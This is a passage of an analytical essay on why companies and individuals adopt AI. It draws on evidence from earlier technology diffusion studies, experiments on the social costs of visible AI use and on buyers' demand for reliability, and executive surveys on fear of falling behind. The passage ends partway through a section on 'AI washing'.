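Van den Bulte and Stremersch looked for signs of both processes in *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, a 2004 meta-analysis covering 52 consumer durables in 28 countries. The ratio of q to p was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, as one would expect if many people were waiting for a price they could afford. The ratio also varied with national culture, which suggests that social influence played some part, but neither result isolates the effect of status.

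### Doctors and a new antibiotic

To learn more than they can from a sales curve, researchers need data on who influences whom. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel collected such data for *Medical Innovation* (1966), a study of the antibiotic tetracycline in four small Illinois cities. They asked doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice or discussion, and used prescription records to find out when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. The study became a standard example of adoption spreading from person to person.

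Later researchers were less sure. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded that contagion was not the main force behind tetracycline's spread. The evidence he did find of contagion was between doctors who held similar positions among their colleagues. This could reflect rivalry, since a doctor might fear losing standing to such a peer who prescribed the new drug first.

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) then added advertising, which the original study had left out. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the drug's first year. Of 141 doctors who had recently adopted tetracycline, 57% named a salesman as the original influence and 7% named a colleague.

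Van den Bulte and Lilien followed 121 of the general practitioners over 17 months, and 105 had adopted the drug by the end. They used four measures of a doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed it, two based on direct contact and two on similarity of position. When they left advertising out of the analysis, all four measures predicted adoption, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure as for one with none. When they added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, all four effects became statistically insignificant.

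This is good evidence that the original study overstated contagion, but it doesn't rule contagion out. The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month and rose with the number of adopters, so the two influences are hard to separate. Later work on the same data accounted for conditions that doctors in the same city shared at a given time, and again found that doctors' networks mattered. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, which studied physicians in Manhattan, found effects of both marketing and contagion, with contagion adding about 11% to the effect of marketing.

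Status in particular did little to explain tetracycline's spread. Once Van den Bulte and Lilien accounted for how many journals a doctor received, the number of colleagues who named that doctor as an adviser did not help predict when the doctor adopted the drug. They also doubted that prescribing another drug from a familiar family would have impressed anybody, so tetracycline is a weak test for a technology as conspicuous as AI. The problem with marketing does apply to AI, because a vendor that courts every large insurer in the same quarter will produce a burst of purchases that looks as if the insurers are copying one another.

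### Hospitals and admired companies

Studies of management techniques give a better view of adopters' motives because they have measured what adopters gained. Many American companies took up total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for reducing errors and improving an organisation's work, in the late 1980s. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used surveys and archives to study its spread among more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters adapted TQM to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard version. According to AcaWiki's page on the paper, the researchers predicted that hospitals which conformed more closely would gain legitimacy but lose efficiency, and the results supported their theory.

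The first hospitals to adopt total quality management seem to have wanted it for what it could do. The hospitals that cared most about appearances adopted it later, apparently because they feared looking behind the times. By then they had had several years in which they could have learned from the first group's results. This fits badly with the idea that status makes organisations adopt too soon, although the later hospitals may still have adopted without evidence that the standard version suited them.

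Legitimacy also had practical value for hospitals. The study measured it by a national accreditation organisation's ratings, and hospitals that fall short of accreditation standards face severe penalties. Staw and Epstein (2000) raised this problem in *What Bandwagons Bring* and instead studied 100 of the largest US industrial corporations, which had more freedom to ignore a fashion. They counted news articles that linked each company with quality programmes, self-managing teams or employee empowerment. They also used a separate measure of whether each company had actually put TQM into practice, and 36 had.

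Companies associated with these techniques did not perform better economically, but the executives, directors and analysts who answered *Fortune* magazine's annual survey admired them more and considered them more innovative and better managed. Their chief executives also received higher pay. Staw and Epstein took account of company size and financial performance, so the admiration was not simply a result of financial success. A company with skilled publicists might still get both favourable articles and favourable ratings. The study also can't show that executives adopted the techniques to win admiration.

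The data on TQM came from George Easton and Sherry Jarrell, whose screening of companies gives a rare measure of symbolic adoption, in which a company displays a technology but makes little real use of it. They approached 207 companies that appeared to have TQM programmes, mostly from annual reports and other public records. Fourteen declined to take part. Of the remaining 193 companies, 17 had no TQM system, and Easton and Jarrell rejected another 53 whose efforts they judged inadequate after interviews with senior managers. More than a third of the companies they could check were therefore doing much less with TQM than outsiders would have supposed.

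### Paying to be seen

The Toyota Prius provides the clearest evidence of a status motive. Its shape is unmistakable, whereas the Honda Civic Hybrid, which had a nearly identical environmental rating, looks like an ordinary Civic with a small badge. *Conspicuous Conservation* (Sexton and Sexton, 2011) used this difference to separate concern for the environment from a wish to be seen caring about it.

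In their model, a driver chooses the Prius if his or her own environmental concern exceeds

θ* = (extra price + loss in driving quality) / z − θ̄

where z is how green the car is and θ̄ is the average environmental concern of the neighbours. Greener neighbours lower the threshold because they think better of a Prius owner. If the first term is 6, a driver whose neighbours average 2 needs a concern above 4 to buy the car, and a driver whose neighbours average 5 needs only a concern above 1.

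Sexton and Sexton compared car ownership across zip codes in Colorado and Washington, using votes and party registration to measure how green each area was. Greener areas should have more hybrids of every kind because more environmentalists live there. But if drivers also want their neighbours' approval, the Prius should gain more than the Civic Hybrid, which looks like an ordinary Civic. The Prius did gain disproportionately in green areas. In the published version (2014), they estimate that drivers were willing to pay an average of $430 to $4,200 for the green signal, depending on where they lived.

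A distinctive car is also easier for neighbours to notice and ask about, so some of the difference could come from learning. Prius buyers paid extra for visibility, but the car also did its job, so their choice shows that status can raise demand for a good product without showing that it makes people accept a bad one. Solar panels are a closer example of people accepting worse performance for status. Sexton and Sexton mention homeowners who put panels on the shaded side of the house because it faced the street, though they do not say how common this was.

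Investors have also rewarded appearances. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that adopted "dotcom" names. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares returned about 74 percentage points more than normally expected, and the gain did not fade afterwards. The gain was similar whether a company had a little or a lot of involvement in the internet. Rau has since described investors in hot markets buying firms with "even a vague connection to the hot industry".

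*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) also found that share prices rose after such name changes, but they rose more when the company made other strategic changes, so investors may have given some weight to substance. Both studies concern a label that costs almost nothing to adopt, so they are better evidence about announcing a technology than about using it.

### Surgery for cervical cancer

Minimally invasive surgery for early cervical cancer spread before anyone had good evidence on survival, and researchers later measured the harm. Radical hysterectomy, a standard treatment for the disease, removes the womb, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. Surgeons traditionally operated through a large cut in the abdomen. In the minimally invasive version, they use several small cuts and a camera, and either hold the instruments directly or control robotic arms from a console.

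The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot for gynaecological operations in 2005. The company had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to ones already on sale, but not that cancer patients lived as long after robotic surgery as after open surgery. Surgeons could see that patients lost less blood and went home sooner, and early comparisons of patient records suggested similar survival. Between 2010 and 2013, about half of the 2,461 American women in a study by Melamed and colleagues (2018) had minimally invasive surgery, in most cases with a robot.

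Rivalry helped to spread surgical robots, which cost between $1 million and $2.5 million each. Li, Gail and colleagues (2014), in *Are Hospitals "Keeping Up with the Joneses"?*, followed 554 hospitals that performed prostate cancer surgery in seven US states. Between 2001 and 2008, 134 of them acquired a robot. The odds of acquiring one were 1.71 times as high for a hospital whose nearest neighbour already had one, after adjusting for size, teaching status, number of operations and urban location. The plausible range for this figure is 1.07 to 2.72.

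This could reflect concern about image, but a hospital without a robot might also have lost patients and surgeons to a nearby hospital that had one. As with tetracycline, a sales team working through one city would also produce the same pattern. Hospitals certainly used the robots to attract attention. *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* (Jin, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2011) examined the sites of 400 hospitals and found that 41% described robotic surgery. Of those sites, 86% claimed that it was clinically superior, 32% claimed better cancer control, and none mentioned any risks. Nearly three-quarters used the manufacturer's pictures or text.

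In 2018, Ramirez and colleagues published the first large randomised trial of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer, *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*. They assigned 319 women to minimally invasive surgery and 312 to open surgery. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the first group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% of the second. The trial's safety committee had stopped recruitment early because of the difference in deaths. In total, 19 women died after minimally invasive surgery and 3 after open surgery.

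Surgeons could not easily have discovered this from their own patients, because the benefits were visible within days but the harm took years to appear and showed up only in large numbers of patients. Three years after the operation, about 6 in 100 women had died after minimally invasive surgery and 1 in 100 after open surgery. A surgeon who performed ten of these operations a year would expect 0.6 deaths within three years among one year's patients with the minimally invasive technique, and 0.1 with open surgery. With either technique, the most likely result would be no deaths.

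This case is strong evidence that skilled professionals will adopt a technology before it has been shown to be reliable. The professionals involved had plenty of evidence about recovery but little good evidence about survival, and they treated the evidence about recovery as if it settled the question of survival.

The trial is much weaker evidence about status. Surgeons did 84% of its minimally invasive operations without a robot, so the danger did not depend on owning a prestigious machine. Informed people also expected the technique to be safe. Ramirez and colleagues designed the trial to check that it was no more than 7.2 percentage points worse than open surgery on cancer-free survival, and Medtronic, which makes instruments for minimally invasive surgery, partly funded the trial. After the results came out, many American surgeons went back to open surgery. Surgeons who had sincerely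 believed in the technique would do that, but so would surgeons who feared lawsuits or embarrassment.

Rivalry may still have contributed indirectly. A hospital that has spent $2 million on a robot to keep up with its neighbour has a reason to use it for as many kinds of operation as possible, including some for which it hasn't been tested. To show that this happened with cervical cancer, researchers would have to compare hospitals that bought robots because of a neighbour with similar hospitals that had no neighbour to imitate. Neither the robot studies by Li and colleagues nor the survival studies made that comparison.

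### How far this carries over to AI software

Most companies can try an AI system far more cheaply than a hospital can try a robot. Cheap trials also mattered in the 1930s, when most Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn planted only a fraction of their land with it in the first years. If a company can test an agent on its own work in a week but still buys whatever its rival bought, its choice is harder to explain by a lack of information and more likely to reflect concern for its image or fear of falling behind.

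However, short trials often miss rare failures. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one of every 200 tasks, on average, has about a 61% chance of completing a 100-task trial without one. How long a mistake takes to come to light also matters more than the price of the product. Doctors could usually tell within days whether tetracycline was working. A programmer also finds out quickly when AI-written code crashes, but one whose code contains a hidden security flaw is more like the surgeon, who sees a quick recovery and learns about the harm years later.

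Software is also easier to drop than a robot that the hospital has to keep busy. A company can cancel a subscription next month, so a purchase made for show should do less lasting damage. This is less true once the company has rebuilt its work around the software or let go of the staff who used to do that work. The TQM studies may be the closest parallel for a company that hasn't gone that far, because outsiders could see that a company had a programme but could not easily see how much the company used it.

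None of the earlier products changed the way AI does. Tetracycline was the same molecule in 1955 as in 1953, so one doctor's experience with it remained useful to the next. The hysterectomy trial recruited patients from 2008 to 2017, long enough for an AI model to go through dozens of versions. Frequent updates can repair a fault for every customer at once, or introduce one, whereas a maker of surgical robots could not repair operations already performed. Diffusion studies give each adopter a single date of adoption, but a company with an AI subscription adopts a new and less familiar product with each update, even if nobody there wanted to be first.

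## Experiments on what AI use signals and what buyers value

If people use AI to impress others, they should use it more when others can see them. Studies of earlier technologies could rarely test such a prediction, because people whose choices are visible tend to differ in other ways from people whose choices are hidden. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides whose choices are visible. In the most direct experiment of this kind, workers relied on AI less when someone was watching, which is the opposite of what a simple status explanation predicts.

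### Workers who rely on AI less when watched

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "truck". For each image, the worker first picked a category and then saw an AI system's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told all the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. Their own first answers were right about 55% of the time.

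The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20. An HR specialist scored the workers to guide those offers. For a randomly chosen third, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and these workers knew this in advance. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI, so no worker had anything to gain by ignoring good advice.

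The unwatched workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images and the watched workers on 26.2%. Final accuracy was 79.1% for the unwatched workers and 76.4% for the watched workers. The watched workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly undid 14% of the unwatched workers' switches in the data, their accuracy fell to almost exactly the watched workers' level.

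In Almog's model of the choice, a worker is right with probability p and the AI with probability κ. The worker switches if

p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty the worker expects for relying on AI, measured in accuracy. If λ is zero, the worker follows whichever answer is more likely to be right. If κ is 0.85 and λ is 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure keeps the first answer although the AI's is the better bet. Now suppose the evaluator admires AI use, so that λ is −0.10. A worker who is 90% sure then drops a good answer for a worse one, which is status-driven over-reliance. Accuracy falls in both cases, and the experiment could have come out either way.

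To find out what the workers feared, Almog offered to leave public feedback on their profiles and let them choose one trait for it to praise. Among workers whose feedback would not reveal their AI use, only 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, and most chose effort. Almog told the other workers that the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average, and 25.8% of them chose confidence. However, Almog also warned this group that heavy AI use might worry future employers. The result therefore shows which trait they thought would reassure employers, but not whether the workers would have been concerned without the warning.

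Some of the rehired workers then acted as evaluators. They scored 20 profiles, and part of their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance on AI, so three accepted recommendations lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. In the model, a worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of.

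The workers' pay depended on the specialist's opinion, so they may have been concerned about their careers rather than their status. Almog addresses this in a companion experiment where other people's opinions had no effect on pay. Participants again relied less on AI when others could see it, even though this lowered their chance of a bonus.

A more serious limit is that each switch showed the specialist that the AI had disagreed with the worker and that the worker had backed down. A manager who sees only that an employee has an AI assistant open doesn't learn anything as embarrassing about the employee. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about visible deference to AI, but weaker evidence about visible use of it.

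### What colleagues and patients think

Other experiments suggest that the workers had reason to worry. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, conclude that AI can raise productivity but that using it "carries social costs". They ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. Employees expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they got help from AI, and observers did judge AI users that way. Observers judged them more harshly than people who got help from a colleague or from other software, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* The judgements also affected hiring decisions in a task with money at stake, where people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often (the team's *Impressions of employees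 who use AI at work*, 2024).

Doctors who use generative AI lose standing even among colleagues who think it is useful. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the doctor scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when using it to check a decision already made, and 3.79 when using it as the main aid to the decision. The same clinicians rated AI as slightly useful for accurate assessment, and a version customised for their institution as more useful. They were volunteers from one health system, surveyed in August and September 2024, when far fewer doctors had used such tools.

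Patients reacted similarly in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*. The 1,030 participants read advertisements for fictional family doctors, some of whom said they used AI while others said they never did. Participants saw the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so it may not fade just because a new generation grows up with AI.

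These penalties apply only to people who admit to using AI or get caught. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports an experiment that showed 647 participants messages and varied what they knew about how the sender had written them. Participants thought much less of senders who they knew had used AI. But if nobody mentioned AI, they judged the sender almost exactly as they judged someone who had written every word. Nearly half of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks, yet they did not suspect the senders of doing the same.

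Keeping quiet about using AI is therefore the safest course, and many people seem to do so. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. The students reported use about 30 percentage points higher for their peers than for themselves. The researchers suspect that students underreport their own use out of shame, but KQED, a public broadcaster in California, notes that they may also overestimate their peers' use.

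The bias could run the other way at work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed with an interviewer that employees might exaggerate their AI use if their employer wanted them to use it. Surveys of AI adoption therefore partly measure what people think they should be doing.

Stigma may also hide AI adoption more than slow it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, cites research showing that people conceal AI use more often when the task is sensitive or the stakes are high. An employer who doesn't know that a report came from an AI system cannot count that system's errors or have someone check its work. People's reluctance to be seen using AI could therefore lead to reliance on untested systems.

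### When AI use helps a reputation

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of fictional CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked whom they would invite to an interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chances of an invitation by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was weaker for graphic designers than for office assistants or software engineers, and stronger among recruiters who often used AI themselves. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work.

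Recruiters were nearly as impressed by candidates who only said that they had AI skills as by those with a certificate. The obvious reason to favor either group is that an employer may need people who can work with AI, but in Spence's model, a claim that anyone can make without effort or expense should not impress recruiters. The recruiters were choosing among invented people and lost nothing if a claim was false, so they may be more careful in practice. If they are not, candidates can gain a lot by simply saying that they are good with AI.

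Among people who already use AI, the penalty seems to disappear without turning into a reward. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. Random labels indicated whether the author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. The engineers rated the same code and its author higher when the label was "senior", but the AI label made no detectable difference. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Some may have missed the label, which was in a short message attached to the code.

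Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gai and colleagues that fits this result. At a large Chinese technology company where 41% of engineers had adopted an AI tool, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the whole effect came from reviewers who had not adopted the tool. In thirteen experiments, however, Schilke and Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, and that this penalty was smaller but still present among people who liked technology.

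The Microsoft result also counts against the fear of seeming behind the times. In Spence's model, outsiders think less of anyone who abstains once everyone else adopts. If the engineers had reacted the same way, labelling code as written without AI would have lowered their opinion of its author, and it did not. But writing one piece of code by hand is a much smaller departure from the norm than refusing to use AI at all, and people other than colleagues also judge engineers.

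How AI use affects a person's reputation depends on who is judging and what they see. The job applicant claims to use AI well. The Upwork worker reveals that AI was right when they were wrong, and the doctor who uses AI as the main aid appears to give it the part of the job that earns respect. Experience may also change how AI use looks. According to the freelancing paper, evaluators penalise novices more heavily for suspected AI use, while established workers can sometimes present it as sophistication.

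A manager who announces that the whole department will use AI agents is more like the job applicant, because the announcement suggests foresight and nobody sees an agent correct the manager's work. None of these experiments tested that case or used investors as the audience. The closest evidence is from the historical studies, which found that companies gained admiration when they adopted fashionable quality programmes and that share prices rose when companies took dotcom names. If AI works the same way, concern for image would encourage executives to buy and announce AI but discourage their employees from openly relying on it. The result would be many unused licences and some unreported use.

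Some workplaces pressure employees to be enthusiastic about AI. One lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they "are in love with AI and won't hear anything bad against it". This is a single anecdote, but it describes one way evidence of failure can go unreported where people adopt AI most eagerly. In 2026, some employers added a material reward to that pressure by holding contests for the heaviest AI users.

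### Mistakes about what AI can do

People also misjudge AI when no one is watching. Well before the current generation of systems, researchers found that professionals made too little use of good algorithmic advice. Almog cites studies of hiring managers, radiologists and judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Other researchers found that people sometimes trusted algorithms more than human judgement. Most of these early tools gave a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, so the studies are a poor guide to how someone will treat an agent that can do a day's work.

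Almog's figures suggest that overconfidence, the usual explanation for ignoring good advice, matters more than concern about image. A worker who always accepted the AI's answer would have been right 85% of the time. Unwatched workers fell 5.9 percentage points short of that and watched workers fell 8.6 points short, so the shortfall without an audience was about two-thirds as large as the shortfall with one.

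Misjudgement can also make people adopt AI too eagerly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task.

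The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts did no better, although they could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers a 38% reduction.

A developer who believes that a tool saves a fifth of the working day has a good reason to buy it, whether or not anyone else finds out. Misperception is therefore a serious alternative to status as an explanation for early adoption. It is also hard to correct, because these developers had used the tools on their own work, as a sensible buyer would, and still thought the tools sped them up when they actually slowed them down. The trial does not show why they were optimistic, though excitement about a new product may have contributed. It also measured speed rather than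 how often the AI made mistakes.

AI tools have improved a lot since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but they probably understate the speedup, since 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially.

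Developers who adopted AI in early 2025 because they thought it was already saving them time were probably wrong, but within about a year they had tools that did save them time. Someone who expected such progress might reasonably have started early to learn. But starting early is a bet on future reliability, and a company that makes the same bet with its customers' records exposes those customers to the current version's failures.

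Users probably still overestimate the size of the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more, and concluded that the two whose public work it could see had both exaggerated.

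A buyer who has merely overestimated a tool should cut back on using it after seeing accurate figures for its speed and errors, unlike one who wants to look advanced.

### What users will pay for

Competition can push vendors to make their products reliable only if buyers value reliability. Choice experiments can show what buyers value by having people choose between products that differ in price and several features. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could also take neither. The plans differed in their monthly price, whether people at the company might read the user's chats, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

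Zou estimated what users would pay for each feature of a plan by dividing the feature's effect on the plan's appeal by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. Users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review of their chats, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their chats out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

An assistant can keep every conversation secret and still give wrong answers, and the plans in this experiment did not differ in how often their answers were wrong. The results show that users will pay for a protection they cannot see working, which is mildly encouraging for vendors that invest in testing. But the plans were imaginary, and the study was by an employee of a company called Profound. More than 80% of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their data, but only 18% had ever paid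 for a plan with better privacy.

The survey also suggests that people can trust an assistant based on a familiar name rather than evidence. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% placed it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figure for Gemini was 60%. For Claude, which is less widely used, it was 41% among non-users and 76% among users. Using Claude may have raised people's trust in it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

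In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The experiment compared 11 ethical principles, one of which covered safety, security and the prevention of harm. Overall, participants most favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, rather than safety. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Such customers would put little pressure on vendors to make their products safer, though people may care more about a concrete failure rate than about a principle.

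Trust in an AI agent may affect whether people pay for it more than how much they pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would pay for AI agents, the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee at all rose by about half with each step up in trust. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relationship with the amount. If reliability affects willingness to pay by raising trust, a vendor with a better record could expect more subscribers but not necessarily a higher fee from each.

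Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, come closer to putting a price on reliability itself. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, and randomly varied whether participants saw one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random draw set the price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, which gave them a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them.

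More errors led to lower bids, but only slightly lower.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the 50-cent prize multiplied by the share of successful attempts. Reducing failures from five to one raised this expected value by 20 cents, but participants raised their bids by only about 6 cents. Their bids were close to full value for the unreliable tool but far below it for the reliable one. A vendor with such customers would recover less than a third of what its improvement was worth to them.

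Some of this caution was reasonable. Ten attempts are a small sample, and success also depended on how well participants wrote instructions for the tool. The stakes were also tiny, whereas an insurer choosing an agent to handle claims has far more to lose from errors. The effect of weak demand for reliability also depends on how vendors compete.

Still, participants gave errors so little attention even though they had seen the tool's record and had their own money at stake. Status cannot explain this, because they had no audience to impress. Researchers could test whether status makes the problem worse by repeating the experiment and telling a random half of the participants that colleagues or an employer would see which tool they chose. If status weakens demand for reliability, errors should lower that half's bids less than the other half's.

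## What companies say about their motives, and what their filings show

The executives who buy AI for a company answer to boards and investors, so workplace experiments may not reflect their motives. Better evidence comes from surveys in which executives explain their decisions, and from comparisons of what companies tell investors with what they do. Executives readily admit that they fear falling behind, but it is much harder to tell whether they fear for their company's image or for its business.

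### What executives admit to

Between February and April 2025, IBM worked with Oxford Economics, an economic consultancy, to survey 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries. In the resulting report, *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (IBM, 2025), 64% said that "the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. The chief executives also reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return in the last few years, and only 16% had spread across the whole company.

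The headline of Mousicos's article on this survey, "Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind", goes well beyond the answers. The statement was about "some technologies", not AI in particular, and a chief executive who had made one small purchase in this way could truthfully agree with it. Agreement therefore doesn't show what share of AI spending is due to fear. Only 37% of the same chief executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, and 65% said their companies were choosing uses of AI by expected return.

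The disappointing returns are also weak evidence of buying for show, because a company that overestimated a tool would miss its target too, and many projects were probably too new to have paid off. IBM sells AI and consulting, so it benefits from the fear it measured. IBM's vice chairman writes in the study's foreword that leaders who don't use AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete".

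WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, worked with the research firm Workplace Intelligence to survey 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe in December 2025 and January 2026. Three-quarters of the executives said their company's AI strategy was more for show than for guiding the company's work. Among the chief executives, 64% feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisation through the change to AI.

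A chief executive who is afraid of being fired may care little about the company's image. That fear is closer to the models of managers' reputations, in which managers copy others to protect their careers. But the question doesn't show what kind of failure the chief executives had in mind. A board might fire one for adopting AI too slowly and another for buying an agent that lost customers' money. Fear of being fired for the second reason is a reason to wait for better evidence.

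Companies also report pressure from investors. Tech.co surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives and managers for its *Study* (2025). Of the businesses that used AI, 58% named pressure from competitors, 41% from investors and 30% from stakeholders. However, the survey asked where the pressure to adopt AI was coming from, which can lead people to name a source even if they adopted AI simply because it was useful.

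Landymore's *Big Businesses Have a Major Problem With AI* describes a Financial Times analysis of what companies said unprompted in filings and on earnings calls, where executives present quarterly results to investors. Over 12 months, 374 of the S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on these calls, and 87% of the calls were "wholly positive" about it. Executives often promised higher productivity but were vague about how AI would produce it. Landymore takes this as a sign that companies adopted AI because everyone else had. The vagueness is consistent with that, but a company with a good use for AI might also be vague to keep rivals from copying it.

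None of these figures measures prestige directly, and executives would probably be reluctant to name it as a motive, but people who sell to them are more open about it. Brejlová's *Strach, prestiž, FOMO. Firmy v Česku investují do AI* ("Fear, prestige, FOMO: Czech firms are investing in AI") quotes David Strejc, whose company Apertia installs AI for businesses. Strejc names fear and prestige among his customers' motives and compares AI to a line in a presentation that the supervisory board expects to see ticked off. He guesses that perhaps one investment in five makes sense and that many of the rest happen because a competitor has AI. This is one consultant's impression of his own market, and his customers may be more confused than most buyers.

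### Image or competitive danger

An executive who reports "pressure from competitors" may be worried about the company's image or about losing customers to a rival. The analyst whom the Financial Times quoted on "fear of missing out" described leaders asking "what if my competitor solves it first?", which is a worry about losing business. In IBM's survey, 61% of chief executives said that competitive advantage depends on who has the most advanced generative AI. Those who believe this have a commercial reason to hurry, even if they are wrong.

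A better survey would ask executives whether they would have bought the system that year if they had to keep the purchase secret. Executives might not answer honestly, but at least the honest answer would be no if they bought it out of concern for image and yes if they bought it out of fear of competition.

Studies of individual users have the same problem. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *The Comparative Trap*, analysed questionnaires from 396 Chinese users of generative AI, 97% of whom were between 19 and 35. Users who habitually compared themselves with others reported more fear of missing out and more "problematic use", which roughly means heavier use of AI and less control over that use. The correlation between comparison and problematic use was 0.46, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

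Zhang and Lee interpret this as a causal chain in which comparison leads to fear, and fear leads to problematic use. However, each person filled in a single questionnaire, so the same correlation could arise if heavy use made people more anxious about keeping up, or if pressure at work caused both. Zhang and Lee also define the fear as a fear of being marginalised or eliminated for failing to master AI, which a young employee in a tight job market could have without caring about status.

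### Talk and hiring at American companies

If some companies adopt AI mainly for appearances, they should talk about it more than they invest in it. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, tested this with 721 US public companies from 2016 to mid-2024. AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI or investment in it. Li left out information and technology companies to focus on investment in AI for a company's own operations rather than for sale.

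Li calls the first measure "AI talk". For each year, a language model trained on earnings calls found the 100 terms whose use was most similar to that of "AI". Li then used ChatGPT to keep only passages about current investment in AI that the company was making itself, with its own skilled staff. The score for a call is

AI talk = 100 × (sum of each term's similarity to "AI" × number of times used) / total words

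If executives speak 4,000 words on a call and use a term with a similarity of 0.7 three times, the call's score is 100 × (0.7 × 3)/4,000, or about 0.05, which is roughly one standard deviation. Most calls scored zero.

The second measure, "AI walk", comes from employees' online résumés:

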